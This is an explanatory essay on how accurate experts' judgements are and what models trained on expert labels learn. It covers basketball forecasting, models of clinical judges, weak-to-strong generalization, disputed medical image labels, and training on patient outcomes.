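The experts predicted play-off series in the NBA, the main American basketball league. The first team to win four games wins the series. For each series, the experts estimated one team's chance of winning each of the seven possible games and its chance of winning the series. The series estimate should follow from the game estimates. If a team has a 65% chance in each of its four home games and a 45% chance in each of its three away games, and the results are independent, it has a 64.1% chance of winning the series. An expert who said 60% would be off by 4.1 percentage points.

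Green and colleagues were therefore measuring *coherence*, which is how logically consistent a person's probabilities are. The experts' average error was 6.8 points, compared with 12.9 for readers of an ESPN basketball blog.

Six months after the 2015 play-offs, an ESPN editor sent the experts a different task. They had to give the chance of getting at least four black marbles when drawing one marble from each of seven jars, each containing 100 black and red marbles. In four of the five sets, the researchers matched the share of black marbles in each jar to the probabilities the same expert had given for the games in a real series. Someone who understood the mathematics of a series could have solved both problems the same way.

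| Same experts, matched problems | Basketball | Jars |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in percentage points | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Answers within 5 points of the correct value | 54% | 28% |
| Answers within 10 points of the correct value | 81% | 44% |

On the jar task, simply repeating the share of black marbles in the first jar would have cut the experts' average error by 4.3 points. The same shortcut would have made their basketball answers worse. An expert's average error on one task was almost uncorrelated with that expert's error on the other (a correlation of 0.08).

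In the fifth set, every jar held 95 black marbles, and most experts put the chance of at least four black marbles at 95%. The correct answer is above 99.98%, because a team with a 95% chance of winning each game would lose only about one series in 5,000. Most of the experts had apparently learned what reasonable odds for a basketball series look like without learning how to calculate them. This supports Simon's view of intuition as recognition, since their skill largely disappeared without the familiar cues.

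Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The experts spent a median of nine minutes on the jars, slower participants did no better than faster ones, and answers improved over the first four sets without any feedback. But the experts estimated the probabilities themselves for basketball and were given them for the jars, and thinking through each game may have helped them judge the series. They may also have believed that one game affects the next, although their series predictions were mostly close to what they would be if the games were independent. Only 44 of the 119 experts ESPN invited took part, though they had been about as coherent on basketball as the rest.

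Earlier tests of experts on abstract games gave contradictory results. To test whether chess grandmasters reason backwards from the end of a game, researchers have used the "centipede game". Two players take turns choosing either to stop the game or to pass, and each pass increases the total payoff. In one study all 26 grandmasters stopped at once, which is the choice that backward reasoning leads to, and in another none of the 16 followed backward reasoning throughout. But players can gain by cooperating in the centipede game and not in chess, so a grandmaster who passes may still have understood the game. The marble task resembles the basketball task much more closely than the centipede game resembles chess.

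The marble result also supports Bolger's objection to testing auditors on artificial puzzles. The basketball experts' probabilities were coherent, but they were still inaccurate for the two series that both groups predicted. Over those 11 games, the experts' mean squared error was 0.318 and the readers' was 0.341, a difference that chance could easily explain. Giving each team a 50% chance in every game would have produced a lower error, 0.25. The underdog won both series, so this was an unlucky sample.

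### Forecasts of AI

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities also test the theory, which came before most of the results. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used Shanteau's table to argue that experts should be poor at this task, because the event would happen once, nobody had received feedback on a correct prediction, and there was no agreed way to break the problem into parts. They also examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

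Armstrong concluded that expert opinion on the date was close to worthless. That is a reason to allow for a wide range of dates, but not to shift the range later or earlier. He thought predictions about what AI systems would be like were more reliable where they rested on arguments that other people could check.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The experts evidently made this systematic error even though benchmark results often arrive within months, which should make forecasts of them easier to learn from. They may have had too few rounds of feedback to correct it, or the pace of progress may have changed after they learned what to expect.

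Benchmarks can also change between the forecast and the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a revised set of very hard mathematics problems, was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems in the benchmark. A forecast about the old problems is not strictly comparable with a score on the new ones, particularly if the old answer key marked some correct answers wrong. Forecasting errors on different benchmarks are also not independent, because the same few AI models usually set the records on all of them. A forecaster who underestimates those models will be wrong on every benchmark for the same reason.

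## What does a model learn from expert judgements?

The simplest way to train a model on an expert is to fit a weighted sum of the cues to the expert's judgements. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found that this *model of the judge* was usually slightly more accurate than the expert, even though it was fitted without the correct answers.

Goldberg reanalysed judgements that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist rated how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients seemed from their scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed these patients as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression for each psychologist that predicted their ratings from the questionnaire's 11 scales, then checked both the ratings and the regression's predictions against the diagnoses.

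Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they imitated. A typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for a typical model's predictions. When Goldberg built the models from 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, 79% of the models were still more accurate than their psychologist. Many users of the MMPI would have expected the models to be less accurate, because they believed that psychosis showed up in complicated patterns of scores, which a weighted sum can't express.

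### Why a copy can beat the original

An expert can judge the same case differently on different days, but a formula always gives the same answer. In the lens model equation, replacing the expert with the formula raises R_s to 1 and removes the second term, so the accuracy of a model of the judge is G × R_e. The table continues the earlier example of two experts, each with G = 0.8, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0.

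| | Predictable task (R_e = 0.9) | Unpredictable task (R_e = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (G × R_e × R_s) | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Model of the judge (G × R_e) | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Best linear model trained on outcomes (R_e) | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The model of the judge is 25% more accurate than the expert on both tasks, a gain of 0.14 on the predictable task but only 0.05 on the other. The second and third rows differ because the expert gives the cues the wrong weights. Collecting more of the expert's judgements won't close that gap, since they would only allow a more precise estimate of the wrong weights.

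Replacing the expert can also be a mistake. The expert who noticed an unrecorded cue on the unpredictable task had an accuracy of 0.48, but a model of that expert has no access to the cue and stays at 0.24. In general, the model wins only if removing the expert's lapses gains more than it loses in unrecorded cues and combinations of cues:

G × R_e × (1 − R_s) > C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, the left side was about 0.07 and the right side just under 0.05, which is why the models outperformed the psychologists only slightly.

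Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average had an accuracy of 0.35, and a model fitted to it had an accuracy of 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the model had little left to remove, and it lost the psychologists' modest skill at reading patterns. But averaging requires all 29 psychologists to rate every new patient, whereas a model needs their ratings only for fitting.

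### How large is the gain in practice?

Across the tasks in their working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of them. Most of the benefit came from modelling novices, for whom the average gain was 0.11, compared with 0.01 for experts. Experts also had a much higher C than novices (0.17 against 0.03), which suggests that they used information the models lacked.

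These figures probably make the models look better than they are, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated them from the same cases that researchers had used to fit the weights. For 200 patients from one hospital, for example, Goldberg found an average gain of 0.05 when he built and tested the models on all 200, but 0.01 when he built them from 33 patients and tested them on the rest.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* reports an average gain of 0.07 over 52 tasks, with 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so their true average gain could be zero. After correcting a subset of the results for measurement error and similar problems, the paper puts the overall gain at 0.23. The two reviews share many studies, so they are not independent evidence.

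The 2016 paper says the model did better than the experts on 42 tasks, but its own list shows that it did better on 35, the same on six and worse on 11. The largest losses, of 0.14 to 0.19, came from a study in which clinicians and students estimated IQ from inkblot results. Models of Hammond's psychologists, who had done much the same task, gained 0.05. The study with the losses used only 30 patients, which is very little data for estimating the weights of ten cues. Models also did worse than insurance managers predicting which salesmen would succeed (by 0.08), polygraph examiners (0.06) and general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant (0.05). For the temperature and precipitation forecasters, the difference was zero, as the equation predicts for people who already apply their rules almost perfectly.

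A committee that chose graduate students provides a real example of all three rows in the table above. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports that the committee's average ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the students. A model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25. A linear model explained four times as much of the variation as the committee did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. All three correlations are low, partly because staff could rate only the students whom the committee had admitted.

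#### Do the expert's weights matter?

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat With Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) found that linear models with random weights also outperformed real judges, provided that each cue counted in the right direction. So when a model of a judge outperforms the judge, little of its success may come from the weights it learned from the expert.

Weights often matter little because cues are correlated. Suppose applicants' test scores and school grades have a correlation of 0.5. If one formula counts tests twice as much as grades and another does the reverse, their predictions still have a correlation of 0.93, because an applicant who does well on one measure usually does well on the other. Similarly, in Goldberg's data, a formula that simply added three of the MMPI scales and subtracted two others had an accuracy of 0.44, close to the 0.46 of the best possible weighted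 sum. The most accurate of the 29 psychologists had an accuracy of 0.39.

On this view, a simple model mostly learns from experts which cues are relevant and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. A modern model that works directly from images or text has to learn from the labels which features matter, without being given a list of cues, so it can pick up far more of both the experts' skill and their mistakes.

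### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Removing an expert's lapses does not correct a mistaken belief that the expert holds consistently. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their judgements will misuse that information too.

Voting shows the difference between random and systematic error. Suppose three experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

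0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

| | One expert | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, independent errors | 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| Right 80% of the time, all wrong on the same cases | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right 40% of the time, independent errors | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

In the second row, the extra experts add nothing because each one repeats the first. In the third, each expert is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding experts makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

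Real experts are usually a mixture of these cases. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on four cases in five, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where appearances mislead. One expert is then right 80% of the time overall, and a majority of three is right about 85% of the time. But a very large panel would be right only 80% of the time, because it would get every ordinary case right and every misleading case wrong, including those a single expert would have got right.

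A model can in effect take a majority vote among experts even if only one expert labels each case. Suppose 1,000 scans show much the same kind of tumour, and one doctor labels each scan. The doctors correctly label 800 of them "cancer" and miss the other 200 through lapses of attention. A model that treats the scans as alike will learn that the label "cancer" has a probability of about 80%. If it always gives the more likely answer, it will be right on all 1,000 scans, even though a fifth of its training labels were wrong. A model that memorises the label of each scan will repeat the doctors' 200 errors.

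The model's accuracy also depends on how it selects its answer. If it output "cancer" at random 80% of the time, to match the labels, it would be no more accurate than the doctors.

### Chess programs that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess. They trained small language models on records of human games from the website Lichess, using only games between players below a certain rating. The models learned to continue a written list of moves, without being given the board, the rules or any information about which players were better.

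Chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500 against a standard chess engine, but only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with roughly the probability it assigns to a human playing it, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move.

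Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that matches its teachers' mixture of answers can't outperform the best of them, because its average score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature brings the mixture close to a majority vote. Weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes.

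The details of the games fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players raised the share of its moves that matched the engine's first choice from 23% to 30%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model improved mainly by avoiding errors at a few important moments.

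A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because those players' moves were less varied, and they measured less variety in those games. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, none of which got much beyond 1,500. Perhaps a small model that isn't shown the board would have struggled to get further whichever players it was trained on.

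Computers had beaten world champions at chess decades earlier, so the models' playing strength was not new. Zhang and colleagues also say that their models removed errors and did not discover ideas beyond those of human players.

#### Experts who know different things

A model can also surpass its teachers by combining what they know. Suppose five doctors each know a different fifth of medicine perfectly and guess at random on the rest, and every question has five possible answers. Each doctor is right on 36% of questions (20% from knowledge and 16% from lucky guesses). On any given question, the correct answer makes up 36% of the labels and each wrong answer only 16%. A model that learns these proportions and gives the most common answer will always be right.

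Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which suggests that fractionated expertise like this need not be a problem for training. The weak point is the assumption that people guess at random outside their speciality. If the other four doctors had all learned the same outdated rule, their wrong answer would get 80% of the labels and outvote the specialist's.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

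A model may also know things that its teachers don't. A fluent French speaker who looks through French essays marked by a beginner could work out that the beginner was checking grammar, then check it much better. The speaker would have learned what task to do from the marks, but not any French.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, then used its predictions on new examples to train a much larger model from the GPT-4 family. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. If the small model scored 60%, the large model trained on its predictions 75%, and the large model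 trained on correct answers 90%, then training on the small model's predictions would have recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the improvement depended on the task:

- On 22 sets of language questions, the largest models typically recovered about half of the gap.
- On chess puzzles, the result ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.
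- When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, they usually recovered only about 10%.

The last task is the one used to build reward models, so the method worked worst where developers rely most directly on human judgement.

The large models also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between a large model and its supervisor was wide, the large model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

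In chess, more data helps a model to average out players' mistakes because a player who blunders today may find the right move tomorrow, and nothing in the position predicts which will happen. But a small model makes the same mistake every time it sees the same example, so a student model trained on its labels could learn all of its mistakes, given enough data and capacity. Burns and colleagues note that unlimited training on such labels should end in perfect imitation.

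The researchers reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helps only if the student's own answers are good, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

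Larger student models agreed *less* often with their supervisors' errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human experts. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so human mistakes may be much easier for it to imitate than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiments and the problem they wanted to solve.

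A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the student's performance depends heavily on how accurate and well calibrated the weak teacher is, and that too much training on the teacher's labels does harm. It also proves that, for tasks with numerical answers and under certain assumptions, the student improves on the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

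Suppose, for example, that house prices rise in a straight line with floor area, and that a valuer's estimates are £5,000 too high on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of £3,000. Measured in thousands of pounds, the valuer's mean squared error is 5² + 3² = 34. A model that can only fit a straight line to many of these estimates can't reproduce the random errors, so its mean squared error is 5² = 25. The improvement is 9, which is exactly the mean squared difference between the model and the valuer. But the model's prices are still £5,000 too high, and no one could detect this from the valuer's estimates alone, because adding £5,000 to every price still gives a straight line.

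### Which mistakes does a model copy?

A model trained on expert judgements can be more accurate than the experts when their mistakes vary from case to case, when different experts know different things, or when the model has already learned something the experts don't know. It tends to copy their mistakes when these follow a pattern that it can detect in its inputs and that nothing else it has learned contradicts.

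Whether a mistake follows such a pattern depends partly on what information the model has. Suppose tired radiologists miss more tumours at night. If each scan's file records the time, a model may learn to predict "no cancer" more often for night scans. Without the time, it can't tell night scans from day scans, and the extra misses are spread over all of them.

Missed cancers can mislead a model even when they are scattered at random among patients. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is cancer 60% of the time, and radiologists miss 30% of those cancers but never raise a false alarm. They will label only 42% of these shadows "cancer" (0.6 × 0.7), so the most common label will be "no cancer". A majority vote can't cancel these errors because they all go in one direction. The model's estimated probability of cancer will also be too low, because it learns how often radiologists say "cancer" rather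 than how often patients have it.

Comparing a model's answers with the labels it learned from won't show whether it has surpassed the experts who made them. Suppose that in a test of 100 scans, radiologists mislabel ten through random lapses and another ten because they all mistake an old scar for a tumour. A perfect model would match only 80 of the labels. A model that avoided the lapses but had learned the mistake about scars would match 90, and so look better. Zhang and colleagues could show that their models had surpassed the players because the result of a chess game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

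## What happens when the experts who supply the labels disagree?

If two doctors label the same patients differently, models trained on their labels may also behave differently. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant rated the same 60 patient records from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six facts such as heart rate and the dose of adrenaline. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there.

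Agreement within the Glasgow hospital was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.383. On the Bern records, the models' kappa was 0.236, and Cohen's kappa for pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about patients who were about to leave (0.174) than about those who were about to die (0.267).

The consultants seem to have weighted the cues differently. One consultant's model relied most on the dose of noradrenaline, and another's on the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing. The consultants also used the scale differently. One put 37% of the records in the middle category, while another put only 3% there. But some of the disagreement in Bern probably comes from the small training set. One consultant gave an E to just one of the 60 records, so that consultant's model had almost no examples of the sickest patients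 to learn from.

### Does a majority vote help?

Developers often combine disputed labels by taking the majority. Sylolypavan and colleagues found that a model trained on the majority rating of all 11 consultants scored only 0.254 on the Bern records, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on the majority rating of only the consultants whose ratings were most "learnable", meaning that a model could reproduce them well, scored 0.438, better than almost all the individual models. They recommend checking how learnable each expert's labels are before combining them.

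The evidence for this advice is weak. A consultant who gave every patient a C would be perfectly learnable, but the labels would be useless. The test also counted only an A as a correct prediction of discharge and only an E as a correct prediction of death, even though a stable patient may stay in intensive care for another day. The models of two of the most learnable consultants correctly predicted the most discharges, which could explain much of the selected group's advantage.

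Sylolypavan and colleagues also ran a version with five hours of readings per patient and looser cut-offs, so that some middling ratings counted as predictions. The selected group's advantage almost disappeared, and the correlation between learnability and performance in Bern was −0.51, compared with 0.51 in the original test. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of expert changes the model, but it doesn't show which experts to choose.

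### Discussing the disputed cases

Experts can also discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared discussion with voting as ways to settle grades for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists independently graded images from a screening programme, then discussed every image they had disagreed on.

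Each specialist alone caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, missing 25 of 210 cases and grading 22 of those 25 as free of disease.

The researchers also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three ophthalmologists and looked for the causes of 193 differences. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease. Dust can appear in the same place in many images, so it can mislead several graders in the same way. Voting doesn't correct these shared mistakes because it removes only random error. Discussion can help where voting fails, because a grader who has noticed a microaneurysm can point it out to the others.

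Some of the specialists' disagreements were about rules, not about what was in the image. Fatty deposits near the centre of the retina can be a sign of swelling, and some specialists had counted deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the standard protocol allowed. Looking more carefully would not have settled this, so they had to agree on a distance.

The same three specialists cast the votes and formed the consensus, so the 88.1% figure does not measure true accuracy. A persuasive specialist could have talked the other two into a mistake. Krause and colleagues suggest that future studies add other kinds of retinal scan, which would provide evidence beyond the specialists' reading of the same photographs.

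The choice of standard also changed how much the AI model seemed to have improved. Krause and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. An earlier model scored 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus, while the new model scored 0.986 against both. The improvement was 0.034 by the majority vote and 0.044 by the consensus. They credit part of it to adjusting the model on 3,737 images with consensus grades, but they also changed its design, image resolution and training data, so it is unclear how much the adjustment contributed.

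### When two sets of labels conflict

Labels can conflict even when the people who made them agree closely. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels that annotators took from the images with labels taken from the radiologists' written reports. Of the 794 positive labels from the images, 469 (59%) were negative in the labels from the reports. Of the 618 positive labels from the reports, 245 (40%) were negative in the labels from the images.

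The annotators who read the reports agreed closely, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.94, but they were all reading the same text. If a radiologist saw something and did not think it worth mentioning, every annotator could agree that it was absent.

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked 120 images from each of two widely used datasets, whose labels came from software that reads radiology reports. Each expert rejected more than half of the labels for lung cancer, pneumonia and collapsed lung. They disagreed with each other about whether the label was right for 47 of the 240 images. In 40 of those cases, one expert accepted the label while the other saw nothing wrong in the image or couldn't make out the condition. This suggests that poor image quality caused many of the disagreements, in which case better-trained experts might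 not have resolved them.

Many developers could not detect disagreements between experts in their own data. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test AI tools on eye images. Of these, 17% had only one grader, and about a third had no information on the number of graders.

### Good scores and disappointed radiologists

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on 11 months of observing managers in a radiology department at a large US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Most of the managers also worked as radiologists. The tools had high published scores, such as an AUC of 0.989 for one that estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, but all five disappointed the managers in the hospital's own trials. One manager complained that the tool meant to outline brain tumours "takes half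 the scalp with it".

The managers first asked how well qualified the labellers were. After the trials, they began to doubt whether even the best radiologists' labels were a sound standard. Radiologists had several accepted ways to outline a brain tumour or estimate skeletal age, and no further test to show which was right. In the mammogram study, the radiologists had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, though comparing them is basic practice. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that labels capture experts' conclusions but not the methods those experts use to deal with uncertainty.

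Disputed labels can't be the whole explanation. The developers of both breast cancer tools had used biopsies or patient follow-up, so their labels did not depend only on opinion. The hospital's trial of the mammogram tool, however, used one radiologist's opinion as the correct answer, and some of the tool's apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. The tools may also have performed badly on images from a new hospital.

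The hospital continued with three of the tools, all trained on expert opinion, while the future of the two breast cancer tools was unclear. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed tool would help. They also accepted some errors from a tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency, because radiologists would still read every image. So how much label errors matter depends on what a tool is for.

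### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, and 20% of the labels in its answer key are wrong. A perfect model disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 80%. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the key, matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

| Model | True accuracy | Score on the test |
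|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Errors unrelated to the labellers' errors | 90% | 74% |
| Copies every error the labellers make | 80% | 100% |

Random errors in the answer key make good and bad models look more alike. Here they shrink a true gap of 10 percentage points to 6, and if 40% of the labels were wrong, the gap would be only 2. The better model still scores higher on average, but the smaller gap is easier to miss on a small test.

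Systematic errors can reverse the order, as the last row shows. This can happen if the same people, or people with the same training, label both the training data and the test. On a large test of this kind, a score above 80% should cause concern, because a model can score that high only by repeating some of the labellers' errors.

If the errors are random and their rate is known, the score determines the model's true accuracy. A model that scores 74% against labels with a 20% error rate is right (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 90% of the time. If nobody knows how the errors are distributed, the score gives only a range. Suppose a model scores 94% and 10% of the labels are wrong. At best, the 6% of labels it disagrees with are all wrong and it repeats the labellers' errors on another 4%, so it is right 96% of the time. At worst, those 6% are all correct and it repeats all of the labellers'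 errors, so it is right 84% of the time.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a model that scores 94% at identifying plasma cells in bone marrow. Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because their profession has never fully defined the category. The disagreement can still matter to a patient. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma requires at least 10% of the cells to be plasma cells of a certain kind, so a few borderline cells in a sample of 500 could decide the diagnosis.

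Taking the majority vote as the label hides disagreement among experts. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that an image called positive by six of ten experts gets the same label as one called positive by all ten. Suppose one model gives the disputed image a 60% chance of being positive, and another gives it 100%. Measured against the majority label, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0, so the overconfident model looks better. Measured against all ten opinions, their average squared errors are 0.24 and 0.40, so the first model does better.

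### Claims of expert-level performance

Disputed labels can also make a weak model look as good as an expert. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists. They compared the answers of three other radiologists and several AI models, including Google's Gemini 3, with the majority label. They scored answers on enlarged hearts with F1, which is high when a reader finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

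| Enlarged heart (F1 score) | Gemini 3 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 images | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Labellers split 3 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labellers unanimous | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The model seems about as good as a radiologist on overall scores, but much worse on the unanimous cases. When five experts split 3 to 2, another expert will match the majority only about 60% of the time and a coin toss will match it 50% of the time, so including these images makes everyone's overall scores more similar.

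The figure of 0.35 is unreliable because only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart. The results for medical devices, such as tubes, are more convincing. On 345 unanimous images, nearly half of which showed a device, the radiologists were right 98% of the time and Gemini 3 only 72%. On images where the labellers disagreed, the figures were 67% and 62%. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for different levels of agreement. This is sensible, but unanimous cases are probably easier than average, so good results on them don't show that a model can handle harder ones.

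Comparisons with experts are also unfair when the experts helped produce the labels they are tested against. Suppose three people label images by tossing coins. Each will match the majority 75% of the time, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others choose the other label. That gives a kappa of 0.5 without any skill. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.622 between individual radiologists and the majority vote, and describes this as substantial agreement. That figure is less impressive if each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority.

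*Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* has a similar problem. A senior expert set the correct answers after seeing the labels of the three experts being tested, and those answers matched the three experts' majority in all 115 treated cases. The experts did better than every AI system, but this method gave them an advantage. Using the answers being tested to set the correct ones can also favour the AI. A commentary on a veterinary study, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, objects that the AI's answers were used to help decide which answers were correct.

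Researchers can avoid this by comparing each expert with the majority of the *other* experts. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, a study of prolonged seizures, uses this method among others.

### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

A model's true accuracy and its measured score can both exceed the rate at which experts agree with each other. Suppose two doctors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A model that is always right would match either doctor's labels 80% of the time, so its measured score would be 12 points above the doctors' agreement rate, and its true accuracy 32 points above.

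How often the two doctors agree limits how accurate they can be. If they agree on 68% of cases, at least one of them must be wrong on each of the other 32%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 84%. Their agreement sets no minimum, because they may both make the same mistake.

Elangovan and colleagues say that when agreement is low, the expected accuracy of any classifier is low too. This holds for a model that behaves like another expert, but a model that predicts the most common opinion can do better. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call a certain kind of shadow abnormal, and five radiologists label each image. A model that always answers "abnormal" would match the panel's majority 68% of the time, while a sixth radiologist would match it 54% of the time. With a panel of 101 radiologists, the model would match the majority about 98% of the time and another radiologist would match it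 about 60%.

This may help explain why models in a study by Richie and colleagues had an F1 score of 67% on a task where humans scored 57%. Elangovan and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that chance variation in the labels could produce such a result, but the example shows that a model can outscore individual experts without luck.

A model's true accuracy depends on how well its inputs predict the criterion, but its score depends on how well they predict the experts' labels, including the mistakes. A model can therefore agree with the experts more than they agree with each other, either because it averages out their random errors or because it copies the errors they share.

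## When are outcomes better labels than expert opinions?

A model trained on radiologists' readings learns what a radiologist would say about a scan. Developers can instead train it on *outcome labels*, which record what later happened or what a test measured. It then learns what tends to be true of patients with similar scans. In the earlier lens model example, a formula trained on outcomes had an accuracy of 0.90 on the predictable task, compared with 0.72 for one trained on the expert's judgements. But that comparison assumed complete and correctly measured outcomes, which are often hard to get.

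### What the standard grade missed in painful knees

Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report considerably more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain comes either from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

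In 2021, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested the second explanation by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. According to slides on the study from the National Academies, the machine learning is very straightforward once the data exist. Every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays matched with patients' reports of pain are much rarer.

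The data came from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295. The average gap between Black patients and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point pain scale. It fell to 9.7 points when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' grade, and to 6.1 when they adjusted for the network's prediction instead.

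| | Radiologists' grade | Network trained on pain |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain explained | 10% | 16% |
| Racial gap in pain explained | 9% | 43% |
| Income gap in pain explained | 16% | 32% |
| Education gap in pain explained | 8% | 30% |

When the researchers predicted pain from the grade and the network's output together, the grade added nothing detectable. The network had apparently captured all the information about pain in the grade, and more. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it was not simply detecting a patient's race and predicting pain from that.

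The comparison is a little unfair to radiologists, since the grade describes joint damage rather than pain. The researchers partly allowed for this by fitting a separate pain level to each grade. The network's predictions still left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using. But the result is good evidence that the X-rays contained information about pain that a model would not be rewarded for learning if it were trained only to copy the grade.

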